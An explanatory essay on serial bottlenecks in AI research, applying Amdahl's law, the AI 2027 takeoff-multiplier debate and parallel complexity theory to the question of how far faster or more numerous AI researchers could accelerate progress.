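# Serial bottlenecks in AI research: what faster or more numerous AI researchers cannot speed up

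## How AI research is done and which steps take calendar time

Serial bottlenecks in AI research are steps that must wait for earlier steps, so adding workers or machines does not make them finish sooner. A training run is the usual example. Researchers cannot know for certain whether a new training method works until they have trained a model with it, and what they try next often depends on the result. These bottlenecks now matter in practice because AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. If such systems come to think much faster than people and run in very large numbers, the speed of AI progress may depend on the steps that take time for reasons other than thinking.

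A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a computer feeds the network a batch of text, measures how badly it predicted each next word, shifts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Each update takes seconds and starts from the parameters that the previous update produced. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as science problems and programming, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Real training also has other parts.

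### One idea, from proposal to product

Suppose a researcher at a large laboratory thinks of a new rule for how far to move a model's parameters at each update. The researcher, or a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs programs on its own), turns the idea into code. They then test it by training one small model with the new rule and another with the old one. They have to analyze the results because a difference between the two models may come from the rule, the random starting point or a bug. If the cause is a bug, they go back and fix the code.

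Many ideas fail at this stage. Those that pass go on to larger tests, because a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. Laboratories tend to test at several sizes in turn, each needing several times as much compute as the last. They could test every size at once, but they would then use most of their chips on ideas that the small test would have ruled out.

Next, the idea has to go into a full training run. A laboratory starts only a few of its largest runs each year and puts many improvements into each, so an idea that is ready a week too late may wait months. Once the run has begun, somebody has to watch it. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, lists more than sixty research tasks and gives this work its own heading, describing it as catching problems as they emerge and bringing the run back to a healthy state. Laboratories seldom publish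 how long all this takes. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, the commenter gw wrote that outside estimates for the largest runs are usually three to four months.

Post-training follows pretraining and includes reinforcement learning. The lab then evaluates the model and decides whether to release it. After a release, it learns from users what its tests missed, and some of those lessons become ideas for new research.

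The durations below are order-of-magnitude estimates and vary widely between laboratories. The last three columns show the effect on a single idea as it moves through the research process, and "more chips" means more chips for experiments.

| Step | Rough duration | Faster thinking | More researchers | More chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | minutes to weeks | shortens it | may help: more people to think of it | no effect |
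| Code | hours to days | shortens it | helps if the work divides | no effect |
| Small test | minutes to a day or two | no effect | no effect | helps up to a point |
| Analysis | hours to days | shortens it | helps a little | little effect |
| Larger tests | days to weeks each | no effect | no effect | helps up to a point |
| Full training run | weeks to months | only speeds repairs | only speeds repairs | helps up to a point |
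| Post-training | weeks | shortens the design of tasks | helps prepare tasks | helps up to a point |
| Evaluation | hours to weeks | shortens the analysis | helps, since many tests are separate | helps with automated tests |
| Release | days to weeks | little effect while people decide | little effect | helps if serving capacity is short |
| Feedback from users | days to months | shortens only the reading of it | shortens only the reading of it | no effect |

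The steps in the table form a short loop and a long one. In the short loop, a researcher can go from an idea through code, a small test and analysis in a day or a week, and may repeat this dozens of times while one large model trains. The long loop includes the full training run and takes months. A laboratory learns much of what it knows from the short loop, but a better pretraining method produces a better large model only through the long one. The steps also depend on each other. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), capabilities advance when all the steps go right together, and a failure at any one can hold back the rest.

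### Speed, numbers and the critical path

Wall-clock time is the time that passes on a clock or calendar, however many people or machines are working. Ten people working at the same time for one day do ten days of labour in one day of wall-clock time.

A project takes at least as long as its critical path, the longest chain of steps that depend on one another. For the new update rule, those steps are writing the code, testing it, training the model and evaluating it. Writing the announcement is not on the critical path because somebody can do it during the evaluation, so doing it ten times faster would not bring the release forward.

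Latency is how long one experiment takes, and throughput is how many experiments finish per week. A laboratory that runs forty one-week experiments at once has a throughput of forty per week, but its latency is still a week, so a researcher who thinks of a new question on Monday gets no answer before the following Monday.

The same distinction applies to researchers. Serial speed is how fast one AI researcher thinks and acts compared with a human. Parallel labour is the number of researchers, human or AI, working at the same time. An AI system at 50 times human speed does eight hours of human thinking in about ten minutes. Fifty researchers at ordinary speed do 50 days' work in a day, but they cannot speed up a line of thought in which each step builds on the last. Neither serial speed nor parallel labour directly speeds up a test already running. For a researcher at 50 times human speed,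 waiting a week for a test is like a human waiting 50 weeks.

### Waiting and lack of compute

People in the field often say that "experiments" or "compute" will limit automated research, but these terms cover two different problems. A compute bottleneck is a limit set by the total computing available for experiments. A serial bottleneck can remain even when computing is plentiful.

Suppose a laboratory has only enough chips to run one test at a time, and each test takes a week. Two tests then take two weeks. If the laboratory doubles its chips, it can run both in the same week. But if the second test is meant to refine whichever setting won the first, it can't sensibly start until the first has ended. Half the chips are then idle or used for other work in the first week, and the two tests still take two weeks, even though the laboratory has enough compute to run both at once.

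A laboratory can finish a test sooner by spreading it over more chips, but only up to a point, because the updates within a run have to happen in order. The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, calls this property of experiments "serial depth". In Trammell's account, more compute allows more streams of experiments, but shortening each stream takes a technical advance such as faster-running chips.

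Security concerns caused something similar at OpenAI in August 2026. The company found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it required all work on the model to move into more secure research environments. Over the next week, the computing assigned to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI tracked fell by 59.2 percent. Increased use by other models offset about 85 percent of that drop. Research on Astra slowed even though chips were available, and buying more would not have sped it up.

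### Fifty times faster and fifty times as many

Suppose a laboratory ran 50 AI systems for every researcher it employs today, and each system was as good as the best human researchers but thought 50 times faster than people. Suppose also that the systems coordinated perfectly and the laboratory had enough chips for every experiment they wanted to start. Any remaining limit on how much faster AI could improve would then have to come from time spent waiting.

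Some invented numbers give an idea of how far apart the answers can lie. Let a cycle of research last ten days, with five days of thinking and coding followed by a five-day test. If the whole ten days were thought, and the work divided perfectly, the two factors would multiply: 50 × 50, or 2,500 times as much research per week. With the test put back in, the thinking shrinks to a tenth of a day and the test still takes five, so the cycle falls from 10 days to 5.1. One line of research then moves just under twice as fast. If the extra researchers can follow 50 lines that have nothing to do with each other, the laboratory completes about 98 times as many cycles in a week. If instead every useful experiment depends on the result of the last one, the extra researchers add nothing, and the gain stays just under two. (Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the general relation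 between the untouched share of the time and the greatest possible speedup.)

The answer depends on how much of the critical path is waiting, how much each discovery depends on the one before, and whether the waits stay as long as they are now. The figure of just under two assumes that AI researchers would keep running five-day tests, which seems too pessimistic. If a five-day test seemed as long to them as 250 days, they would have good reason to look for a shorter one, or to start work on several possible outcomes at once.

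Still, some waiting would probably remain. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory whose engineers want to lower production costs. No number of extra engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. Trammell does not think this limit is permanent. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let the engineers run tests in parallel that they now have to run in sequence.

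### Why forecasts of a software intelligence explosion depend on the answer

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion", because it could design even better machines. A software intelligence explosion is a narrower idea, in which AI progress accelerates because AI systems improve AI software, without more hardware. Software here covers nearly everything apart from the chips, including training methods, network design, data, and the programs that turn a model into an agent. The best-known statement of the idea is *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper estimates that the first systems able to fully automate AI research could perhaps produce dramatically more advanced ones within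 months, even with a fixed stock of chips.

Leaving hardware out of the loop removes the longest waits, those for chip factories and data centres, but not the wait for training. Forethought treats this wait separately from the limit that a fixed amount of computing puts on how many experiments can run in parallel, and says that training each new generation of AI could take months. If every generation needed a three-month run, there could be only four generations a year, however clever the researchers were, although each might be a bigger step than the last. If the runs grow shorter as the software improves, generations can follow one another faster and faster. Forethought considers this plausible because better algorithms have steadily reduced the computing needed to reach a given level of performance. Trammell is less sure, and expects the explosion to go ahead as in the usual models, to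 come more slowly, or to shrink to a faster but steady rate of growth, depending on how quickly research becomes easier to divide.

A change that takes three months leaves less time to test safeguards or pass a law than one that takes five years. Many proposals for governing AI work by tracking chips, so they could fail to catch an explosion in software alone. Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, summarises a July 2025 workshop where participants with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress to very advanced systems or a plateau well short of that. Participants broadly agreed that an explosion is possible and worth preparing for now.

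As of late 2026, AI agents take part in most of the research loop at the leading laboratories, under human direction. They write code, watch training runs, find faults and carry out well-defined studies. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its agents finish nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers give them. It also reports that, by Anthropic's own index, the AI model Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February, where "led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue, and OpenAI's researchers complain about the agents' judgment.

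The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks examining how this has affected Anthropic's pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, tentatively attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is good evidence that waiting has not yet stopped the speedup, but it does little to show at what point waiting would stop it, since even the worst case of the ten-day cycle allows research to go nearly twice as fast.

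## Amdahl's law applied to AI research

Amdahl's law gives the greatest speedup a project can get when only some of its steps become faster. Let s be the serial fraction, the share of the original time that goes to steps the speedup leaves untouched. The other steps took a share 1 − s, and if AI does them k times faster they now take (1 − s)/k. The whole project takes s + (1 − s)/k of its old duration, so:

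speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

As k grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches its upper limit, 1/s. For the ten-day research cycle with its five-day test, s is 0.5, so faster thinking could never make the cycle more than twice as fast.

| Serial fraction | Speedup if the rest runs 50 times faster | Speedup if the rest runs 500 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.96 | 2.0 | 2 |
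| 20% | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 5% | 14.5 | 19.3 | 20 |
| 1% | 33.6 | 83.5 | 100 |

With a serial fraction of 20 percent, a further tenfold gain in thinking speed would barely increase the overall speedup. Halving the serial fraction would help far more, raising the speedup from 4.6 to 8.5 with k still at 50. Even a serial fraction of 1 percent reduces the fiftyfold gain by a third.

### How the bottleneck moves

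When a laboratory speeds up one step of its research, the other steps take a larger share of the total time. In a hypothetical research cycle of 100 hours, coding takes 50 hours, analysis and planning 20, waiting for an experiment 25, and review by a colleague 5. The rows below show how the cycle changes as the laboratory speeds up one step after another.

| Change | Coding | Analysis | Experiment | Review | Total hours | Speedup |
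|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20 | 25 | 5 | 100 | 1 |
| Coding 50 times faster | 1 | 20 | 25 | 5 | 51 | 2.0 |
| Analysis 50 times faster | 1 | 0.4 | 25 | 5 | 31.4 | 3.2 |
| Experiment cut to a fifth | 1 | 0.4 | 5 | 5 | 11.4 | 8.8 |
| Review cut to a tenth | 1 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.5 | 6.9 | 14.5 |

Review took a twentieth of the original cycle, so nobody would have tried to speed it up first. Once the experiment is cut to five hours, review takes 44 percent of the total, and another fiftyfold gain in coding speed would save less than an hour.

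Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (June 2026), describes how human code review became a new bottleneck at the company as AI produced more code. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported about four times the output they would have had without AI, though Anthropic suspects the true gain was somewhat lower. That spring, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated in *My picture of the present in AI* that the speedup in serial research engineering at the leading companies was only about 1.6 times. These figures measure different things, and lines of code overstate productivity, so nobody can calculate a serial fraction from the differences between them.

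The Anthropic case also departs from the formula in two ways. First, in Amdahl's law, a step that nobody speeds up takes as long as before, but code review can become slower because there is eight times as much code to review. Second, AI can speed up code review too. Claude now reads every proposed change at Anthropic, and in a retrospective test, this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

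### Amdahl's computers and Gustafson's larger problems

Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, made the original argument against a fashion for building computers out of many processors. Amdahl (1967) estimated that 40 percent of the instructions in ordinary production runs were "data management housekeeping", which appeared to be sequential. Designers of a dedicated machine might cut that share by a factor of two, but were very unlikely to cut it by a factor of three. The whole computation could then run at most five to seven times faster, however many processors shared the remaining work. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential speed improves by nearly as much. He was fairly hopeful that it would, since engineers had repeatedly overcome bottlenecks in ways no one had foreseen.

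Two decades later, a team at Sandia National Laboratories ran three engineering simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors and got speedups of 1,016 to 1,021. The serial parts took 0.4 to 0.8 percent of the time. If those had been shares of a fixed problem on one processor, Amdahl's formula would have allowed speedups of only about 110 to 200. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, explained the difference by noting that people usually use a bigger machine to run a finer grid or more time steps in about the same time, rather than to run the old problem faster. The parallel part of the work then grows with the machine, while the serial part, such as loading the program, stays roughly constant.

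Gustafson's formula for the speedup from N processors is s′ + (1 − s′)N, where s′ is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine. With 50 processors and a serial share of 20 percent, it gives 40.2, while Amdahl's gives 4.6. Shi (1996) nevertheless argued in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* that the two laws are identical. The example supports this. On a single processor, the enlarged job would take 40.2 times as long, and the serial steps would make up only about 0.5 percent of that time. Amdahl's formula with s at 0.5 percent and k at 50 also gives 40.2.

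A laboratory whose researchers think 50 times faster could keep its ten-day cycle and put 250 days' worth of thought into each five-day test. By Gustafson's measure, it would do 25.5 times as much work per cycle. But it would still get one test result every ten days, so the extra work would matter little unless 250 days of thought led to a much better test than five. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes a similar distinction, using a model of AI-assisted work in which human thinking about new problems is the serial part. More agents let people get through more routine problems in the same time, but they don't speed up a problem that is new throughout.

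### The AI 2027 multipliers

The best-known dispute over Amdahl's law in AI forecasting concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. Its companion, Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), estimates that AI could go from replacing the best programmers to outdoing people at every cognitive task in about a year. The estimate relies on an AI R&D progress multiplier for each of four milestones. A multiplier of 5 means that one week of research with AI brings as much software progress as five weeks without it, on roughly the same hardware.

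| Milestone | Multiplier | Median time to the next milestone with humans alone | Largest serial fraction that Amdahl's law would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: does the best coder's work, faster and in many copies | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap at all | 20% |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the best researcher's work, faster and in many copies | 25 | 19 years | 4% |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | 250 | 95 years | 0.4% |
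| Artificial superintelligence: much better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 | | 0.05% |

The last column is simply one divided by the multiplier. In a ten-day cycle, 0.05 percent is about seven minutes.

Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for waiting by assuming that the superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but do little to shorten experiments or the discussion of results. They based their multiplier of 5 on what a laboratory could do with such fast coding. It could concentrate its chips on the best project (1.5 to 3 times faster), use smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste fewer of them (1.2 to 2) and design richer ones (1.1 to 1.5). Multiplying these speedups, with a small deduction because copies of one AI tend to miss the same things, gave 5.8. They rounded this down to 5 and called it a guess.

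For the first and largest of those factors, Kokotajlo and Lifland reason that a team which normally gets a fifth of the chips could go about five times faster with all of them, because fast coding would let it start each experiment soon after the last. But the extra chips do little unless the team has five useful experiments to run at once, or a run finishes almost five times sooner on five times the chips.

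### Newman's objection

Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, objected that real research could not speed up so evenly. The argument in Newman's *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) goes roughly like this:

1. By the forecast's own medians, superintelligence is more than a century of unaided human work away. It can arrive within a few years only if the multipliers reach the hundreds and then the thousands.
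2. AI research is made up of many unlike activities. Besides designing and running experiments, people collect and clean data, build evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety, and the list keeps growing.
3. Some of these activities will resist automation for longer than others.
4. Great skill at one activity can't always make up for slowness at another.
5. So the activities that resist will cap the speed of the whole, and the large multipliers will fail.

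In the comments, Newman gave an example in which AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1 percent of the work. AI becomes vastly superhuman at 150 of them and moderately superhuman at 40, but gives little help with the other ten. Those ten make up at least 1 percent of the work, so progress can be at most 100 times faster. Newman added that in practice the law often starts to limit progress at speedups as small as twofold.

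Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a simpler version of this. In their example, an AI is poor at carrying out experiments, which take half of researchers' time, but superb at choosing them. Even if it did nothing to shorten that half, progress could more than double, because each experiment would be more informative. Newman's fourth premise is a response to this argument. Newman granted that better choices help, but thought AI would learn to choose experiments well only long after learning to carry them out, and that progress is not simply the product of a few such factors.

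### The replies and what Newman conceded

Greenblatt's main reply was that a superhuman AI researcher, by definition, can do the whole job of the best human researcher, including whichever part is hardest for AI. An AI that was useless at ten activities wouldn't yet have reached the milestone, so the multiplier of 25 wouldn't apply.

The second reply was that these AI systems, by definition, also work 30 times faster than people and have 30 times as many copies as there are human researchers. Even if they are only as good as people at Newman's ten bottleneck activities, and extra copies don't help there, they finish that 1 percent of the work in a thirtieth of the time. This raises the ceiling on the overall speedup from 100 to 3,000. Greenblatt still thought the forecast's multipliers were too high and its estimates of how long humans alone would take were somewhat too long, and on balance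 expected a somewhat slower takeoff.

Lifland argued that research taste multiplies the value of all the other work and isn't many separate skills that could each lag behind. Lifland also expected automation to advance more evenly than Newman did. Hour-long programming tasks are easy to grade, but a months-long project is as hard to grade halfway through as vaguer kinds of work. An AI that has learned to handle such projects should therefore be well on the way to handling the vaguer work too.

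In the comments, Newman agreed that the Amdahl argument had rested mainly on a misreading of the milestones, and in a follow-up post withdrew the claim that the law would limit progress once AI had reached each one. Newman still thought that milestones this broad might take longer to reach than the forecast allowed. Newman also found the very large multipliers hard to accept with a fairly fixed supply of computing, data and human experts, but granted that this might be a failure of intuition.

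I think that concession on unautomated thinking tasks was right, but it settles less than it seems to. Greenblatt's definition removes the milestone's weak spots by making it harder to reach. The superhuman coder also leaves most planning and judgement to people, so Newman's original objection still has some force against the multiplier of 5, as Greenblatt partly acknowledged. The forecasters later moved in this direction. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the earlier forecast that December, puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because it projects smaller speedups before that point.

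### Experiments do not run faster for a faster researcher

Greenblatt's figure of 3,000 assumes that the AI does the 1 percent of work that is hardest to speed up. Suppose instead that the AI does all 200 activities instantly, but that researchers used to spend 1 percent of the total time waiting for training runs. The overall speedup then cannot exceed 100, however capable the AI is. Greenblatt allows for this in replies, limiting the thirtyfold argument to work without an "environmental bottleneck", such as being able to run just one experiment. But Greenblatt then treated the problem as a shortage of compute, and a laboratory with plenty of chips may still have to wait for training runs.

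The milestone definitions have the same gap. A footnote in *Takeoff Forecast* defines "30x" as how fast the AI completes tasks, excluding experiment bottlenecks. Kokotajlo and Lifland do account for these bottlenecks when they estimate the multiplier of 25, and one of their methods does so through compute alone. A researcher who works 30 times faster on the same chips has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of work. Drawing on informal polls, they guessed that a tenth of the compute would cut the pace of research to 40 percent, and so a thirtieth would cut it to about 22 percent. This reduces the 30-fold speedup to about 7, and adjustments for the extra copies, higher skill and lack of diversity bring it to 26.

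Polls about losing compute probably underestimate how much waiting for experiments would slow down researchers who think faster. A person with a thirtieth of the chips can still run one small test overnight and read the result in the morning, but a faster thinker could do more work in that time and so would be held up more by the wait.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also used an earlier survey, in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast, and estimated how much faster AI would advance overall. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times and averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average, because about half of current progress comes from growing compute, and multiplied by 2.5, because the AI systems would all match the best researchers, to get 24. The survey is better evidence than the polls because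 respondents had reason to think about waiting as well as chips, but it is still five people's guesses about a situation nobody has seen.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) treat hard-to-automate tasks and slow processes, such as training runs, as separate obstacles. They find indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough, but they report no direct evidence of how tightly slow processes would limit progress. Benchmarks are little help here because they don't measure how long it takes to learn whether an algorithmic improvement worked, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out.

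### Where research may not fit the formula

Amdahl's law is arithmetic, so it holds whenever its assumptions do. It assumes that a project consists of the same tasks in the same order before and after the speedup, and that each task contributes as much as before. Research may violate all of these assumptions.

The tasks can change because researchers choose their methods partly by how long they take. A commenter on Newman's post gave the example of aircraft. Judging by evolution, one might conclude that no one could build a flying object far heavier than the biggest bird in only a thousand years, since some parts of the process need millions. People built aeroplanes by using only methods that fit into years. A very fast AI might likewise rule out month-long experiments and look for discoveries it can make with small models in minutes. Newman replied that quick tests on small models might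 improve some aspects of a model and miss others that matter. Economists study the same issue as substitution, the extent to which more of one input can make up for less of another.

A laboratory can also change the order of its work by starting the next experiment before it has finished analysing the last, or by dividing a problem so that many agents work on it at once. Trammell, writing for Epoch AI, counts Anthropic's work on coordinating teams of agents as a technology for this. Trammell thinks such technology has historically kept up well enough that a lack of research inputs has been the more important limit. It might not keep up if automation made those inputs grow very quickly.

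The value of each step matters most for the AI 2027 figures. If better choices make every experiment v times as informative, the formula becomes v / (s + (1 − s)/k), and the ceiling rises from 1/s to v/s. In the ten-day cycle with its five-day test, a laboratory that followed a single line of work would need experiments about 13 times as informative as today's to reach a multiplier of 25, and about 1,000 times to reach 2,000.

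In *When Decades Become Days*, a later essay, Newman sketched how four gains might multiply to 2,500: choosing experiments ten times better, learning five times as much from each, eliminating the bugs that waste half of them, and using 25 times less computing per experiment. But the last gain mainly lets a laboratory run more experiments at once. It shortens the critical path only if the smaller experiments also finish sooner or the extra ones don't need each other's results. Without that gain, the multiplier is 100.

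Kokotajlo and Lifland write that without better choice of experiments, hardware and latency would bring sharply diminishing returns, but they think AI at the limits of intelligence could choose experiments at least 1,000 times better than people do. Their evidence is a survey of eight current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The median answer implied that a company where everyone had the best researcher's taste would progress 3.25 times as fast as one where everyone had the median researcher's. The superintelligent AI researcher is defined as two such steps above the best human. Two steps multiply progress by 3.25 squared, or about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. A rougher extrapolation of the same kind raises it to 2,000. The survey is some reason to expect gains beyond the best human, but it compared people who all wait about equally long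 for their results, so it can't show how much good taste helps a researcher for whom every wait is 30 or 100 times as long.

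## Problems that more processors cannot speed up, and whether research is one

Amdahl's law takes a task's serial fraction as given and doesn't explain why some tasks have a large one. Computer scientists address that question with a theory that sorts problems by how much extra processors can speed them up. The theory suggests an argument that research has to go step by step.

### Work and depth

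The work of a computation is its total number of operations. Its depth is the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Depth corresponds to the critical path of a project.

Adding up 1,000 numbers takes 999 additions, which one processor has to do one after another. With 500 processors, each can add one pair, which leaves 500 sums. The next round leaves 250, the one after that 125, and after ten rounds only the total remains. The work (the number of additions) is 999, and the depth (the number of rounds) is 10.

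In 1974 Richard Brent showed roughly how long a computation with work W and depth D takes on p processors:

time ≤ W/p + D

The bound follows from sorting the operations into D rounds, so that each operation needs only results from earlier rounds. With p processors, a round of w operations takes w/p steps, plus at most one more for the remainder, so the D rounds together take at most W/p + D steps. No schedule can take fewer steps than the larger of W/p and D, so this one takes at most twice as long as the best possible. For the 1,000 numbers, 100 processors need at most about 20 steps, and a million processors still need 10.

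Krötzsch (2025) points out in *Complexity Theory*, a university lecture, that a parallel method is easy to run on fewer processors. Each processor does more of the work, and the time may rise in proportion. Finding a method that keeps many processors usefully busy is harder.

### A chain that nobody knows how to shorten

For some problems, nobody has found such a method. One example is to start with the number 2 and repeatedly square it, divide by a fixed number N, and keep the remainder for the next squaring. With N = 77, the sequence runs 2, 4, 16, 25, 9. If N is the product of two secret primes of about 300 digits each, no published method can reach the trillionth remainder without doing the squarings in order, given any practical number of processors. Extra processors can share the arithmetic inside one squaring, but they can't start the next squaring until that one is finished.

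Cryptographers use this to build time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has spent a certain amount of time computing. Ronald Rivest set one at MIT in 1999 that he intended to take 35 years. *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019) reports that Bernard Fabrot solved it in April 2019, after running ordinary software for three years and three months. A second team solved it the next month, after two months on specialised hardware. *Scalable Time-Lock Puzzles* (2023) uses the case to show how hard it is to predict a solver's speed. The second team still went through the whole chain, but about 20 times faster than Fabrot because each squaring took less time.

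Nobody has proved that the squarings are unavoidable. The best evidence is in *On the Security of Time-Locked Puzzles and Timed Commitments* (Katz, Loss and Xu, 2020), which showed that any speedup would be as hard as factoring N in a restricted algebraic model of computation. Chains that cryptographers trust this much are rare. *Time Lock Puzzles from Randomized Encodings* (2022) reports that people had proposed essentially only this candidate in 22 years.

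The chain is long only for people who don't know the two primes. Rivest knew them, so he could set the puzzle without computing for decades. He could use number theory to replace the enormous exponent with a much smaller one, after which a few thousand multiplications were enough.

### When dependent steps can still run in parallel

A problem can look just as sequential and turn out to be shallow. For example, suppose each of 1,000 numbered boxes holds a slip with the number of another box, and the task is to start at the first box and follow the slips for 1,024 moves. Each move depends on the last, so the task seems impossible to do faster than one move at a time.

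But suppose each box has its own processor. In the first round, every processor finds where two moves from its box lead. In the second, each processor joins two of these double moves into a jump of four. After ten rounds, each has found where 1,024 moves lead. The work has risen from about 1,000 operations to about 10,000, but the depth has fallen to 10.

Repeated squaring has the same form, since each remainder determines the next. The trick fails there because it would need a box for each of the roughly 10^600 possible remainders. A chain is therefore hard to shorten when it could pass through too many places to work them all out in advance and nobody knows a pattern for skipping ahead.

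### P, NC and the circuit value problem

Complexity theory makes this precise by measuring how the time needed grows with the size of the input, n. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that one processor can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The class NC contains those that many processors working in parallel can solve much faster, in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the logarithm of n. The number of processors may itself grow as a fixed power of n. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) notes that for inputs of 64,000 to a million items, the logarithm is 16 to 20 and its square is 256 to 400.

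Every problem in NC is also in P, because one processor can do the work of many by running their tasks one at a time. It is not known whether P contains any other problems. The standard candidate is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates given the values of its inputs. The obvious method is to work through the gates in order, since each gate needs the outputs of earlier ones.

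This problem is P-complete, which means that a fast parallel method can translate every other problem in P into it. The translation works because a circuit can reproduce any step-by-step computation, with one layer of gates for each step. If somebody found a fast parallel method for solving this problem, every problem in P would have one too, and P would equal NC.

Most complexity theorists believe that P ≠ NC, but nobody had proved it as of October 2026. The date matters because AI systems are settling old questions in this field quickly. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results from an unreleased OpenAI model as of 7 October, contains dozens of advances in theoretical computer science but no separation of P from NC. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reported that in November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP conjecture.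 P ≠ NP was still unproved on 3 December, when Lance Fortnow wrote about it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). A proof of P ≠ NP would not by itself settle P versus NC.

Despite its title, *Intrinsic Sequentiality in P* (Wei, 2026) does not settle the question either. In Wei's problem, a token passes through a series of relays. Wei proves that no NC circuit can carry out this process if it must perform every handover in order. A circuit that only had to output the final answer could combine the handovers in pairs, as with the boxes.

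A proof of P ≠ NC would still allow large, useful speedups on P-complete problems. It would show only that no practical number of processors can solve these problems in time that grows as a power of the logarithm of the input size. A problem would still count as inherently serial if a parallel method cut its n sequential steps to the square root of n, which would reduce a million steps to a thousand.

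### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to machine learning. Its hypothesis is that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision making and predicting how physical systems move, needs more sequential steps, not just more parallel computation. The paper refers to NC as TC, and calls a problem inherently serial if it lies outside this class.

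Liu and colleagues prove two main results, the first about diffusion models, which produce an image or a text by removing noise over many rounds. They show that the rounds, though sequential, add almost no useful depth. Even with unlimited rounds, a model whose network has a fixed number of layers can solve only problems that a circuit of fixed depth could also solve. The proof assumes that the model is well trained and that the space of solutions stays simple as the problem grows.

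The second result concerns an agent that sees both a circuit with its inputs and a separate, plain chain of gates. The agent must commit to one and then select gates from it. If all the selected gates output 1, its reward is the depth of the deepest gate selected. To choose well, the agent has to judge how deep the 1s reach in the circuit, and earlier theorists had shown that even estimating this to within a constant factor is P-complete. So if P ≠ NC, no fast parallel method can choose even approximately well in every such case.

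Liu and colleagues make the broader conjecture that four kinds of problem are inherently serial: predicting cellular automata (grids of cells that update by simple local rules), many-body mechanics, sequential decisions, and answering mathematical questions. The support is uneven. Others have proved that predicting certain cellular automata is P-complete. For mathematical questions, Liu and colleagues rely on the resemblance between school word problems and circuits, and on experiments in which longer chains of reasoning beat a majority vote among shorter ones at the same total length. Those experiments are good evidence about how current models perform, but they can't rule out a parallel method.

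Liu and colleagues also tried to extend the theory from finished models to the training of models, but they report that they found no existing theorems and could not prove any themselves. The theory therefore doesn't cover what AI research would need it to cover, since research is a search for methods that nobody has yet.

### Does research have the same structure?

An argument from this theory to research might run as follows:

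1. Researchers design each experiment using the results of earlier ones.
2. They cannot find out where such a chain leads without going through it in order.
3. Progress depends on reaching the end of that particular chain.
4. So a laboratory cannot progress faster than the chain allows, however many researchers and chips it has.

The first premise is largely true, and an example from Liu and colleagues helps show why it matters. A language model with 96 layers can process an existing text of 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words) in 96 sequential steps. Writing a text of that length takes 3,145,728 steps, because the model has to choose each token before it can start on the next. Similarly, a laboratory could repeat a hundred published experiments all at once, but the people who first designed them often had to wait for one result before they knew what to try next.

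But some of this dependence exists only because it saves compute. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 candidate training speeds and wants the fastest one that keeps a model stable. Repeatedly testing the middle value and discarding half the range takes ten tests in a row. Testing all 1,000 values at once takes one round. A record of a researcher using the first method would show a chain of ten tests, even though the problem has a depth of one.

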